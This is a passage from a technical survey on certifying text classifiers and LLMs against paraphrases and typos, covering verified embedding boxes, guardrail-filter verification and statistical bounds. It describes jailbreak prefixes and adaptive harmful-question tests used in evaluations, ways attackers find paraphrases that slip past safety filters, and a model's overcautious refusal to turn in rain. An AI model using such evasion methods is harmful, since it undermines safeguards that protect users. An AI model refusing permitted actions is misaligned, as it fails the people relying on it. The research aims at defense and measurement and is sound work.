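| One code per connected group, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
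| Balanced groups, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced version lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 points but gives an exact guarantee for a full-sized BERT. The typo corrector has the more ambitious goal of restoring the original word, but it sometimes picks the wrong one, and nobody can check its output for every possible misspelling.

In another test, the attacker could shuffle all the letters of a word except the first and last. The guaranteed accuracy rose to 81.4%, even though Jones and colleagues used the cruder method of one code per connected group. A likely reason is that being a shuffle of another word is an equivalence relation. "Form" and "from" must share a code, but a chain of shuffles from either word leads only to other shuffles of both. Paraphrase, as readers judge it, is not an equivalence relation, because a chain of paraphrases can lead to a sentence that no longer paraphrases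 the first.

For typos, the definition of the attack determines which texts are in the set, so nobody has to judge whether they keep the original meaning. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms, though chains of near-synonyms would again merge "good" with "bad". They consider rearranged sentences harder. Their conversion treats each word separately, so it cannot give two sentences with different word orders the same form.

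A language model could rewrite every incoming text in plain standard English, which would in principle cover all paraphrases. Like the typo corrector, it would often produce the right standard text, but without proof that it does so for every wording.

### Formulas as canonical forms

A canonical form for whole sentences should be easiest to find in mathematics, because a theorem has a precise meaning and Lean has a precise notation for it. Language models already translate theorems stated in ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalization. The resulting formula could serve as a canonical form if every wording of a theorem produced the same formula.

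Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested how rewording theorems affects their translation into Lean. On undergraduate theorems, the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that Lean accepted as well-formed rose from 37.5% with the original wording to 47.2% with Claude's paraphrases, but for GPT-4o mini it fell from 9.7% to 7.0%.

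These figures show sensitivity to wording, but they don't show whether two wordings lead to the same formula, because Moore and Shah compared each output with a reference rather than with the output for the other wording. They also had a model write the paraphrases by translating the formal statements into English, so the paraphrases may keep some of the formula's structure, which could make them easier to translate back.

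Feng and colleagues made the direct comparison with their 60 rules by translating each theorem before and after one small rewording and using an automatic prover to check whether the two formulas were equivalent. For four OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, the reported share of equivalent pairs was between 19% and 56%. Even these figures seem too high, because a pair counts as equivalent only if Lean accepts both formulas, and the paper reports that Lean accepted both in only 7% to 21% of pairs. Either way, most of the failures were invalid code. For instance, after a change from "if $|G| = 132$ then $G$ is not simple" to "$|G| = 132$ implies $G$ is not simple", o1 used a name that doesn't exist in Lean's library.

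When Lean accepted both formulas, they were usually very similar, but they must be identical to serve as a canonical form. In a sample of 401 such pairs, 266 had exactly the same structure. One model translated "there is an infinite number" and "there exists an infinite number" into different but mathematically equivalent formulas, and the prover failed to show the equivalence. A classifier that reads the formulas could still label the two differently.

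Identical formulas can also be wrong. One theorem states that the whole numbers modulo $n$ do not form a group under multiplication. From the original wording, o3 produced a formula meaning that no operation makes these $n$ elements into a group. That is false, because addition does, but the prover found the formula equivalent to the benchmark's reference. When "Prove that" became "We show that", o3 wrote that some element has no multiplicative inverse, which is what the theorem means. Feng and colleagues count this as a failure caused by the paraphrase, although a stable translator would have repeated the false formula.

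In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested fidelity by making small changes that a translator ought to preserve. They altered a number (such as changing "$2x = 14$" to "$2x = 16$" in a proof where 14 is correct), reversed a symbol or removed the reason for a step. The seven models they tested mostly failed to carry such changes into the formal version and often restored the original content. Rewording a correct proof also changed how often the models translated it correctly.

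Correcting a wrong number may help someone who wants a finished proof, but it is a serious fault in a canonical form because it gives two texts with different meanings the same formula. A program that standardised film reviews this way might treat "barely" in "barely worth watching" as a slip and remove it. The classifier would then have a valid certificate for giving "barely worth watching" and "worth watching" the same label.

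## Certifying regions of sentence-embedding space

A canonical form must give all paraphrases of a text exactly the same representation. A less demanding approach asks only that their representations lie close together. A sentence encoder $E$ turns each text into a vector, and a small network $N$ turns the vector into a label, so the whole classifier is

$$f(x) = N(E(x)).$$

Suppose that a region $R$ contains $E(x')$ for every paraphrase $x'$ of $x$, and that $N$ gives the same label at every point of $R$. Then $f$ has a certificate that covers every paraphrase, even one that shares no word with the original. Existing tools can check that a small network gives one label throughout a region. Proving that the region contains every paraphrase is harder, and the methods developed so far do not do it.

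### How to build and check a box

Casadio and colleagues developed the most complete method of this kind and applied it to two safety filters. One filter recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, so that a chatbot can decline to give advice. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 3,400 questions about the speaker's identity and 3,400 other sentences, and the medical dataset contains 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 other sentences.

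A program makes variants of a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" by mistyping letters or by deleting, repeating or reordering words. Casadio and colleagues use two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, to reword whole sentences. The encoder turns the original and six word-level variants into seven vectors, one per sentence.

The next step is to enclose these vectors in a region. The tightest convex region is their convex hull, but computing it for $p$ points in $m$ dimensions takes on the order of $p^{m/2}$ steps. The vectors here have 30 coordinates, so seven points would take about $7^{15}$ steps, or nearly five trillion. Casadio and colleagues therefore use a box, which requires finding only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.

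A box aligned with the coordinate axes can be much larger than necessary. In two dimensions, the smallest such box around $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is a square of area 1, most of it far from either point. Casadio and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, then rotate the axes towards them. In the example, this puts one axis along the diagonal, and the box shrinks to the line segment between the two points.

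The network then trains on the boxes. For each box, a search starts at a point inside, repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the network's error, and returns to the box whenever it leaves. The network learns to correctly label the worst point the search finds.

Finally, a verifier checks each box. One verifier, Marabou, uses the fact that a ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once Marabou fixes one of these cases for every unit, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can decide whether any point in the box gets the wrong label. A network with 128 ReLU units has up to $2^{128}$ combinations of cases, but bounds on each unit's input rule out most of them. Marabou is complete, so with enough time it either proves the box safe or finds a vector in it that the network mislabels.

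### The embedding gap

Most vectors in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof about a box mostly covers points that no text can produce, and nobody can inspect the box to see which sentences it contains. An encoder can also put sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues call both problems the "embedding gap", and they propose reporting three numbers for any set of regions $R_1, \ldots, R_l$.

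Verifiability is the share of the regions for which the verifier proves that $N$ gives the intended label everywhere. Generalisability is the share of test variants whose vectors fall inside at least one region. If $T$ is the set of those vectors, then

$$\text{generalisability} = \frac{|T \cap (R_1 \cup \cdots \cup R_l)|}{|T|}.$$

Embedding error is the share of regions that contain a sentence of the wrong class. If $T'$ is a set of vectors of sentences from other classes, then

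$$\text{embedding error} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}[T' \cap R_i \neq \emptyset].$$

Verifiability comes from proofs, whereas the other two numbers depend on which sentences somebody chose to test.

### Small cubes and boxes built from variants

The simplest region is a cube around a sentence's vector, in which each coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The table compares two sizes of cube with boxes built from sentence variants, which are word-level edits for robot questions and Polyjuice rewordings for medical queries. The networks were trained on the same kind of region that the verifier then checked.

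| Region | Verified, ordinary network | Verified, trained network | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions: cube, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 88.7% | 98.2% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions: cube, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions: box from word edits | 11.7% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Medical: cube, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.09% |
| Medical: cube, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 38.0% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
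| Medical: box from rewordings | 61.6% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

The figures for the smallest cubes come from ERAN, a verifier that uses approximate bounds, and the others come from Marabou.

Judged by verifiability alone, the smallest cubes are best, but they cover almost nothing. Only 10 of 11,209 new variants of the medical queries fell inside one. At the other extreme, a single box around all the robot questions, trimmed to exclude the other known sentences, contained 50.9% of the robot questions' variants, but no network passed verification on it.

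The boxes built from variants improve on cubes. For robot questions, the box from word edits has about the same volume as the larger cube, so its advantage must come from its shape. Together, the boxes fill only about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ per cent of the smallest box around the training sentences, yet nearly half of the new variants fall inside them. Training on the boxes also matters, since merely adding the variants to the training data left verifiability at 11.3% for robot questions and reduced it to 38.2% for medical queries.

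The last column counts every region, including those that failed verification. If the variants are spread evenly across the regions, the proofs for the trained networks cover about 21% of the new variants of robot questions (45.1% of 47.7%) and 24% of those of medical queries. The new variants are also edits of the same training sentences, and for robot questions they include only typos and word-level changes. The 47.7% is therefore little evidence of how well the boxes would cover a question written from scratch.

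Casadio and colleagues later added rewordings by Vicuna and removed variants whose cosine similarity to the original was too low. This time they counted only variants inside verified boxes. For the best network, they verified 73.5% of the medical boxes, which contained 70.6% of the medical variants, and 21.9% of the robot boxes, which contained 21.7% of the robot variants.

The two pairs of figures may match so closely because the test reused the variants that were used to build the boxes. Each box contains the variants used to build it, so verifying 70% of the boxes would automatically cover about 70% of those variants. The test included 15,530 medical variants, exactly the number generated to build the boxes. The percentages therefore probably don't measure coverage of unseen wordings.

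### Wrong sentences inside a verified box

Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. Casadio and colleagues use this pair to describe a hypothetical danger. If the second sentence fell inside a verified box for robot questions, a correct proof would guarantee that the network treats it as a robot question, even though it isn't one.

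They then found real cases. "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a verified box for robot questions. So did "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person", which asks about computers in general.

The measured embedding error was small. In the worst experiment, 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes (0.09%) contained a known sentence of the wrong class, and no medical box did. But only about 744 of the robot boxes had passed verification, and the error count seems to cover only those, since it changes with the network even when the boxes stay the same. If so, the error rate among verified boxes is about 0.4%.

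The measure also misses errors that enter when the boxes are built. It tests variants of sentences from the other class, but a faulty rewording of a robot question is part of the box from the start. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer deserved the original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. If a fifth of the rewordings were faulty, independently of each other, a box built with five of them would have a 67% chance of containing at least one faulty sentence. The true share of such boxes is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on ambiguous questions and the similarity filter removes some faulty rewordings. The two judges also often disagreed about which sentences were faulty, but the share could still be far above 0.09%.

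False alarms from these two filters do limited harm, because a chatbot that says unprompted that it is a machine, or declines a harmless question, is only a nuisance. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify boxes only around the sentences that the filter must catch. But a network that flags everything would pass every test, and training on the boxes pushed the networks in this direction. With the smallest encoder, recall (the share of robot questions that the filter catches) rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, while precision (the share of flagged sentences that are robot questions) fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest encoder, precision fell from 96.7% to 60.2%.

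### How much of the classifier the proof covers

The verified network has 30 inputs, a layer of 128 units and a layer of 2, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The encoders that feed it range from about 22 million parameters to 2.7 billion, and the verifier does not check them. The certificate covers a new paraphrase only if the encoder maps it inside the box, and the method does not prove that it will.

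CISS, a method from Zhao and colleagues that adds noise to a sentence vector, proves that the vectors stay within a fixed distance, but only for synonym substitutions and a shallow encoder. A similar proof for free paraphrase would need a description of all the paraphrases and a way to follow them through a deep network. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters. BERT has about 110 million, and current language models have many billions. Casadio and colleagues therefore suggest putting a small verified filter in front of a large language model to send risky questions to a tightly controlled rule-based system.

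To check whether a text is covered, a developer can compute its vector and compare each coordinate with the limits of the box, but running the classifier on the text would be just as easy.

The choice of verifier makes a large difference even on such small networks. For the medical boxes built from Polyjuice rewordings, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%, Marabou 82.2% and ERAN 57.4%. The paper's text ranks Marabou above α,β-CROWN, but its results show the reverse. If both tools are sound, Marabou failed to prove at least 6% of the boxes because of time or other practical limits, even though those boxes contained no wrongly labelled vector.

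#### safeNLP in the verification competition

Casadio and colleagues also used their method to create safeNLP, the first language benchmark for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. It entered the competition in 2024 and was one of 25 benchmarks in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools overall, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second, PyRAT third, CORA fourth and nnenum sixth. At least four of the seven entered safeNLP: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum.

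The ranking combines scores from all the benchmarks, including several on image recognition, so it doesn't show which tool is best on sentences. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A high score on safeNLP therefore means that the tool proved the property or found a counterexample for many boxes, not that the sentence classifier was robust.

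### A closed-form test for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a filter that blocks harmful text on its way into or out of a language model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) adapted the rotated boxes to such filters, but drew each box around many harmful texts instead of around variants of one sentence. A certificate for such a box would guarantee that the filter catches every text whose vector lies inside the box.

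They verify only the last step of the classifier, which computes a single score from the vector $v$ that the rest of the network produces:

$$f(v) = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The filter blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let the box contain all vectors with $l_i \le v_i \le u_i$. Each coordinate contributes $w_i v_i$ to the sum, and this contribution is smallest at one end of the interval, whatever the other coordinates do. The smallest possible sum is therefore

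$$z_{\min} = \min(w_1 l_1,\, w_1 u_1) + \cdots + \min(w_d l_d,\, w_d u_d) + b.$$

Since $\sigma$ never decreases, the box passes if and only if $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$. This is the interval bound for a linear layer, which is exact here because no later layer can loosen it. Computing it takes only one pass through the coordinates, even for a classifier built on a model with eight billion parameters.

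A small example shows how the test works and how it can mislead. Suppose three harmful texts have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,4)$, and let $w = (2,-1)$, $b = -1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. All three texts have $w \cdot v + b = 1$ and a score of about 0.73, so the filter blocks them all. The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second, so

$$z_{\min} = \min(2, 6) + \min(0, -4) - 1 = 2 - 4 - 1 = -3.$$

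The box fails because the score at this corner, $(1,4)$, is about 0.05, even though none of the three texts is near it. Rotation solves the problem here because the three points lie on a line, so the rotated box is that line segment, and every point on it scores 0.73. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and don't lie on a line, so even a rotated box has many empty corners.

#### Every configuration failed

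Kezins and colleagues trained guardrails based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and built boxes from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless text. They tried one large box for each model and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. Every configuration failed for all three models at both thresholds they tested.

They also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the harmful vectors, made of one or more Gaussians with weights $\pi_c$, means $\mu_c$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$. The score before $\sigma$ then follows a normal distribution for each component, so the share of the fitted distribution that the filter catches has an exact formula:

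$$\text{coverage} = \sum_c \pi_c \left[ 1 - \Phi\left( \frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - (w \cdot \mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c w}} \right) \right].$$

The table gives this coverage with two other measurements. The main threshold is the score that best separated 100 harmful test exchanges from 100 harmless ones. The lower threshold is the lowest score among the harmful exchanges.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | BERT |
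|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Harmful test exchanges caught | 85% | 100% | 86% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.070 |
| Coverage, main threshold | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Lower threshold | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Coverage, lower threshold | 98% | 80% | 100% |

Coverage is an average over a fitted distribution, not a worst-case guarantee, and an attacker needs only one harmful text that gets past the threshold. BERT's coverage at the lower threshold rounds to 100%, yet at least one known harmful exchange scored 0.070 and would get past it.

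The averages may be inaccurate. With BERT, the filter caught 86% of the harmful test exchanges, but its coverage is only 55%. With Llama, it caught 100%, but its coverage is 80%. These gaps may exist because the 100 test exchanges are easier than the rest, especially since they also helped set the threshold, or because the Gaussians fit the vectors poorly. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between coordinates because they had too few examples to estimate them. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges each filter catches would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the lowest scores.

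### Does a failing point reveal a real hole?

Kezins and colleagues call the failures "safety holes". Their test finds a vector that the filter would let through, but they cannot turn that vector back into a text, and possibly no text produces it.

When a box passes, the guarantee holds for every text inside it, even if the box also contains empty points, which no text can reach. A failure alone doesn't prove that the filter would miss a harmful text, because the cause may be an empty point such as the corner $(1,4)$.

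The lowest scores in the table are the strongest evidence for real holes. Some of the harmful exchanges used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold, including one whose prompt is a list of sexist statements about wives and women drivers. Kezins and colleagues cite these misses as proof that the failures aren't just a product of loose boxes.

However, anyone could have found these misses by running the filter on the 10,000 exchanges. The single large box was also certain to fail, since it contained missed texts. The cause of the smaller boxes' failures is less clear, because the clustering method can leave unusual texts out of every cluster. A more informative experiment would remove the missed texts, rebuild the boxes and run the test again. Any remaining failures would come from points that match no known text, and someone would then have to search for a text near those points.

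Some boxes also contained harmless text. Only 56% of the held-out exchanges inside GPT-2's single box were harmful. A correct classifier would score the harmless ones below the threshold, so it would fail the test too. In Llama's box, 89% of the exchanges were harmful, but the box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful exchanges, so even if it had passed, the guarantee would not have covered most harmful text.

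### One model for meaning, another for the label

In the financial attack of Can Türetken and Leippold, an attacker looks for paraphrases that one model considers close to the original and another considers far from it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn this idea into a theory. An encoder $e_P$ measures meaning, and a rewording $x'$ counts as a paraphrase if

$$\|e_P(x') - e_P(x)\| \le \eta.$$

The classifier has its own encoder, $e_M$. The question is how far $e_M(x')$ can move while $x'$ stays within the limit $\eta$.

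Text changes in discrete steps, so the theory replaces it with a smooth approximation. Suppose that $q$ numbers, $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_q)$, describe small changes of wording around $x$, with $u = 0$ for the original. For very small changes, both vectors move approximately in proportion to $u$, by $J_M u$ for the classifier and $J_P u$ for the meaning encoder, where $J_M$ and $J_P$ are matrices of derivatives. With

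$$A = J_M^\top J_M \quad\text{and}\quad B = J_P^\top J_P,$$

the squared lengths of these movements are $u^\top A u$ and $u^\top B u$. The attacker wants the first to be large while the second stays below $\eta^2$. The best achievable ratio between them is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u},$$

which is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair $(A, B)$, meaning the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au = \lambda Bu$ has a non-zero solution. In this approximation, the classifier's vector can move by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

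Suppose there are two directions of rewording, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A change in the first direction moves the classifier's vector three times as far as the meaning vector, while a change in the second moves it half as far. The ratios of squared lengths are 9 and 0.25, so $\lambda^* = 9$, and limiting the meaning vector's shift to $\eta = 0.1$ limits the classifier's to 0.3. Rewording the text in the first direction is the more effective attack because it moves the classifier's vector further for the same change in the meaning vector.

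A larger shift doesn't necessarily change the label. Suppose the last step of the classifier is linear, and let $\gamma$ be the distance from the original's vector to the boundary between two labels. If

$$\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*} \le \gamma,$$

no shift within the limit can change the label. This certificate assumes that the vector moves straight towards the boundary. A sharper version considers only movement along $w$, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary:

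$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} \le \gamma, \qquad \Sigma_w = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w.$$

In the example, let $\gamma = 0.2$. The general certificate fails because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. But if only rewordings in the second direction move the vector towards the boundary, the largest relevant shift is 0.05, so the sharper certificate succeeds.

#### What the certificate assumes

The calculation is a proof about the smooth approximation. Extending it to actual paraphrases would require showing that the $q$ numbers describe every paraphrase within the limit, including those that restructure the whole sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari present the approximation as a local model and do not claim that paraphrases form a smooth space.

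The movement must also be nearly proportional to $u$. They prove that the error from this assumption is at most of order $\eta^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. A rigorous certificate would have to add this error to the shift before comparing the total with $\gamma$. That requires a bound on how sharply the encoder's output can curve. For a deep network such as FinBERT, they measure the error on examples but don't prove a bound.

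The meaning encoder must also respond to every direction of rewording. If a change moves the classifier's vector but not the meaning vector, the ratio is infinite and no certificate is possible. In their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to the diagonal of $B$ to avoid this.

Even when all of this holds, the certificate covers closeness in one encoder and not sameness of meaning.

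### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on 190 sentences of financial news that FinBERT labelled correctly. Their meaning encoder was the same small sentence encoder that Casadio and colleagues used. They tried two ways of obtaining the $q$ numbers. One gradually blends each word of the sentence with other words. The other takes up to 40 real paraphrases of each sentence and treats mixtures of their vectors as further possible rewordings, though most of these mixtures don't correspond to any actual sentence.

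The general certificate was very pessimistic because the directions that move FinBERT's vector furthest are mostly not the ones that change its label. The median ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $\Sigma_w$ was about 110 with blended words and 30 with real paraphrases. Since the shift depends on the square root of these quantities, the general certificate overstates the relevant movement by a factor of roughly 10 with blended words and 5 with real paraphrases.

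A certificate that holds only where the linear approximation is accurate would also probably contain none of the generated paraphrases. The approximation was accurate up to a limit of about $\eta = 0.03$, but none of the paraphrases fell within the limit until $\eta$ reached about 0.25, some eight times larger. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different constructions.

The theory did much better at finding fragile sentences. The ratio $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ estimates the smallest $\eta$ at which the label can change. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested this estimate on pairs of sentences in which only one had a label-changing paraphrase within a typical distance. The estimate ranked that sentence as more fragile in about 91% of pairs. Its correlation with the distance to the nearest label-changing paraphrase was a more modest 0.58. A developer could use the estimate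 to decide which texts to examine first.

The estimate was less reliable for predicting how many labels an attacker could change. With the real paraphrases, the linear theory predicted that up to 97% of the sentences were vulnerable. Searching all the available paraphrases changed the label for at most 39%, and searching random sets of four changed it for 11%. The linear theory overestimates vulnerability at large distances, but the search also missed possible attacks because its paraphrases left most of the relevant direction unexplored.

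A failed search would count as evidence of robustness if the candidates were dense enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if every allowed change of wording, except those very near the limit, has a candidate within $0.1\eta$, a failed search certifies the label up to $0.8\eta$, again only in the linear approximation. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with $q$. With the 32 directions used in the blended-word experiments, the search would need on the order of $10^{32}$ candidates, but at most 40 paraphrases are available for each sentence.

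## Statistical guarantees over random paraphrases

A few hundred paraphrases are enough for a guarantee if it only has to hold for a paraphrase drawn at random from a known source. Let $D(x)$ be the source, such as a particular language model with a fixed instruction to reword $x$. The failure rate is the probability that a random paraphrase changes the label:

$$p = \Pr_{x' \sim D(x)}[f(x') \neq f(x)].$$

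A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the probability $p$ that a random paraphrase causes a failure. This is weaker than a worst-case certificate, which rules out every failure in a set, but it requires no access to the classifier's internals and so works for the largest language models.

### No failures in 300 draws

Suppose a tester draws 300 paraphrases of the film review independently, and the classifier labels all of them "positive", like the original. If the failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of 300 successes would be at most $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

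With no failures in $n$ draws, the upper limit at confidence $1 - \alpha$ is the solution of $(1-p)^n = \alpha$, which is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

If a model makes no errors on $n$ independently drawn random paraphrases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate over that paraphrase distribution is about $3/n$. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 draws, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

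If $k$ of the $n$ draws fail, the limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \alpha.$$

Three failures in 300 draws give an upper limit of about 2.6%. This is one side of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The full interval also has a lower limit and splits $\alpha$ between the two, which raises the upper limit for no failures in 300 draws from 0.99% to 1.2%.

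A test with too few altered inputs cannot certify a model, however stable the model is. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports such a case for a BERT model. The certificate required a lower confidence limit of 99% on the success rate, but the test used only 100 altered inputs per example. At the chosen confidence level, even 100 successes give a lower limit of only 94.8%. The test would have needed at least 528 inputs per example.

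The formulas also assume independent draws from a fixed source. If a tester asks a language model for 300 different rewordings in one reply, each rewording depends on those before it, so the calculation does not apply. Koomullil treats independent sampling, like the correctness of the paraphrases, as an assumption that must be stated in a certificate.

The guarantee also depends on whether the tester draws many paraphrases of one text or one paraphrase each of many texts. In the second design, the failure rate is an average over texts. If one text in 200 changed its label under every paraphrase and the others never did, the average would be only 0.5%.

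### Attackers and other paraphrasers

A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows some paraphrases to fail, and an attacker needs only one. Even an attacker who just samples the same paraphraser and submits every result will probably succeed. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a thousand tries have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. An attacker who ranks the candidates first, as in the attack on financial classifiers, should need fewer tries.

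A different paraphraser may also fail more often. Suppose a second source $D'$ writes in a clipped style that the first never uses, and the classifier mislabels every clipped text. The failure rate could then be zero for $D$ and 100% for $D'$. The two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the sources,

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t} |D(t) - D'(t)|,$$

where $t$ runs over all texts and $D(t)$ is the probability that $D$ produces $t$. The distance is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common. Two language models seldom write exactly the same long sentence, so the distance between them is often close to 1 and the limit is of little use.

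Some methods work with more than one paraphraser. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible answers designed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced the original paraphraser, the sets contained the correct answer for 89.8% to 90.7% of fully reworded questions on three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a limit measured with one paraphraser holds for texts from another.

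### Lumos and earlier certifiers

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced Lumos, a programming language for statistical guarantees about language models. A Lumos program generates a random prompt by picking nodes at random from a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text, and inserting the text into a template. It then sends the prompt to the model and calls a judge, which marks the answer as acceptable or not. Lumos repeats this a set number of times and can then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable answer.

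Researchers had already written separate certifiers for several properties of language models. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote three of them in Lumos:

| Property | Random prompts | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in conversation | A path through a graph of related harmful questions, one question per turn | No harmful answer in any turn |
| Equal treatment | Two prompts that differ only in, say, a person's gender, after the same random prefix | The two answers don't differ in a biased way |
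| Medical knowledge | A question built from a random part of a graph of drugs and diseases | The correct option |

The conversation test also has an adaptive version, in which the next question is less similar to the harmful goal if the model refuses and more similar if it complies. In the test of equal treatment, the prefix is a known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The program randomly mixes in extra instructions, such as an order never to include warnings.

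Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote new tests, including one in which a driving simulator produced random scenes and a model that handles images and text had to say whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. Using 200 scenes per condition, they estimated with 95% confidence that Qwen2-VL-7B had a 78% to 88% chance of answering correctly in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. They call the answers in rain unsafe, though declining to turn because of poor visibility seems more like excessive caution.

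Another test measured how often a model keeps an email address private after a random jailbreak prefix. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. They also bounded the probability over all the answers a model could give to each prompt, which gave an average interval of 52% to 76% for Qwen-3 4B. They explain that the two intervals don't overlap because the sampled answers follow the model's default settings for choosing words. A statistical guarantee therefore depends on how the model generates answers as well as on where the prompts come from.

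None of these tests uses paraphrased prompts. A Lumos program can call an outside tool to paraphrase a prompt, but the tool's output isn't guaranteed to be correct, and faulty paraphrases would inflate the measured failure rate.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest attainable for real deployments, because some local failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs and proofs that follow the computation through a network don't scale to current models. The argument is persuasive for ordinary users, who don't choose their wording to exploit the model. But the claim is too strong in general, because voting over copies of the input with random deletions also treats the model as a black box and gives a worst-case certificate, though only for a few word edits.

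### When failures are rare

If plain sampling finds no failures, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero, so the test can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from exactly zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a single fixed prompt, where the randomness is in the model's answer.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the possible answers form a tree. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. The method uses a rule of thumb based on the model's internal vectors to explore the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the method adds the branch's probability to a running total. Unexplored branches can only add to the true probability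 of harm, so the total is a valid lower bound, with no risk of error from an unlucky sample. Choosing branches poorly lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling found no harmful answers. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful answers ran from zero to between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the model's settings. With the same budget, the tree search gave proven lower limits on that rate of between about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ and $6 \times 10^{-7}$. Harmful answers are therefore possible, but the true rate could still be several per cent.

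A similar method could work for paraphrases, because a language model also assigns a probability to every paraphrase it might write. The total probability of the paraphrases known to fail is a lower limit on $p$. One minus the total probability of those known to pass is an upper limit, which a guarantee needs. However, the upper limit is low only if a manageable number of paraphrases account for nearly all the probability. A partial paraphrase also can't be counted as passing or failing, because later words can still change the label. Nazeri and colleagues leave random prompts to future work.

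### Certificates for random formatting changes and typos

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, want a guarantee that doesn't require many runs of the model for each prompt. They work with the margin, the gap between the score of the correct label and that of its closest rival. A random change to the prompt reduces the margin by a random amount, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this amount can be far above its mean. In the simplest form, the model keeps the correct label for at least a share $1 - \varphi$ of the random changes if

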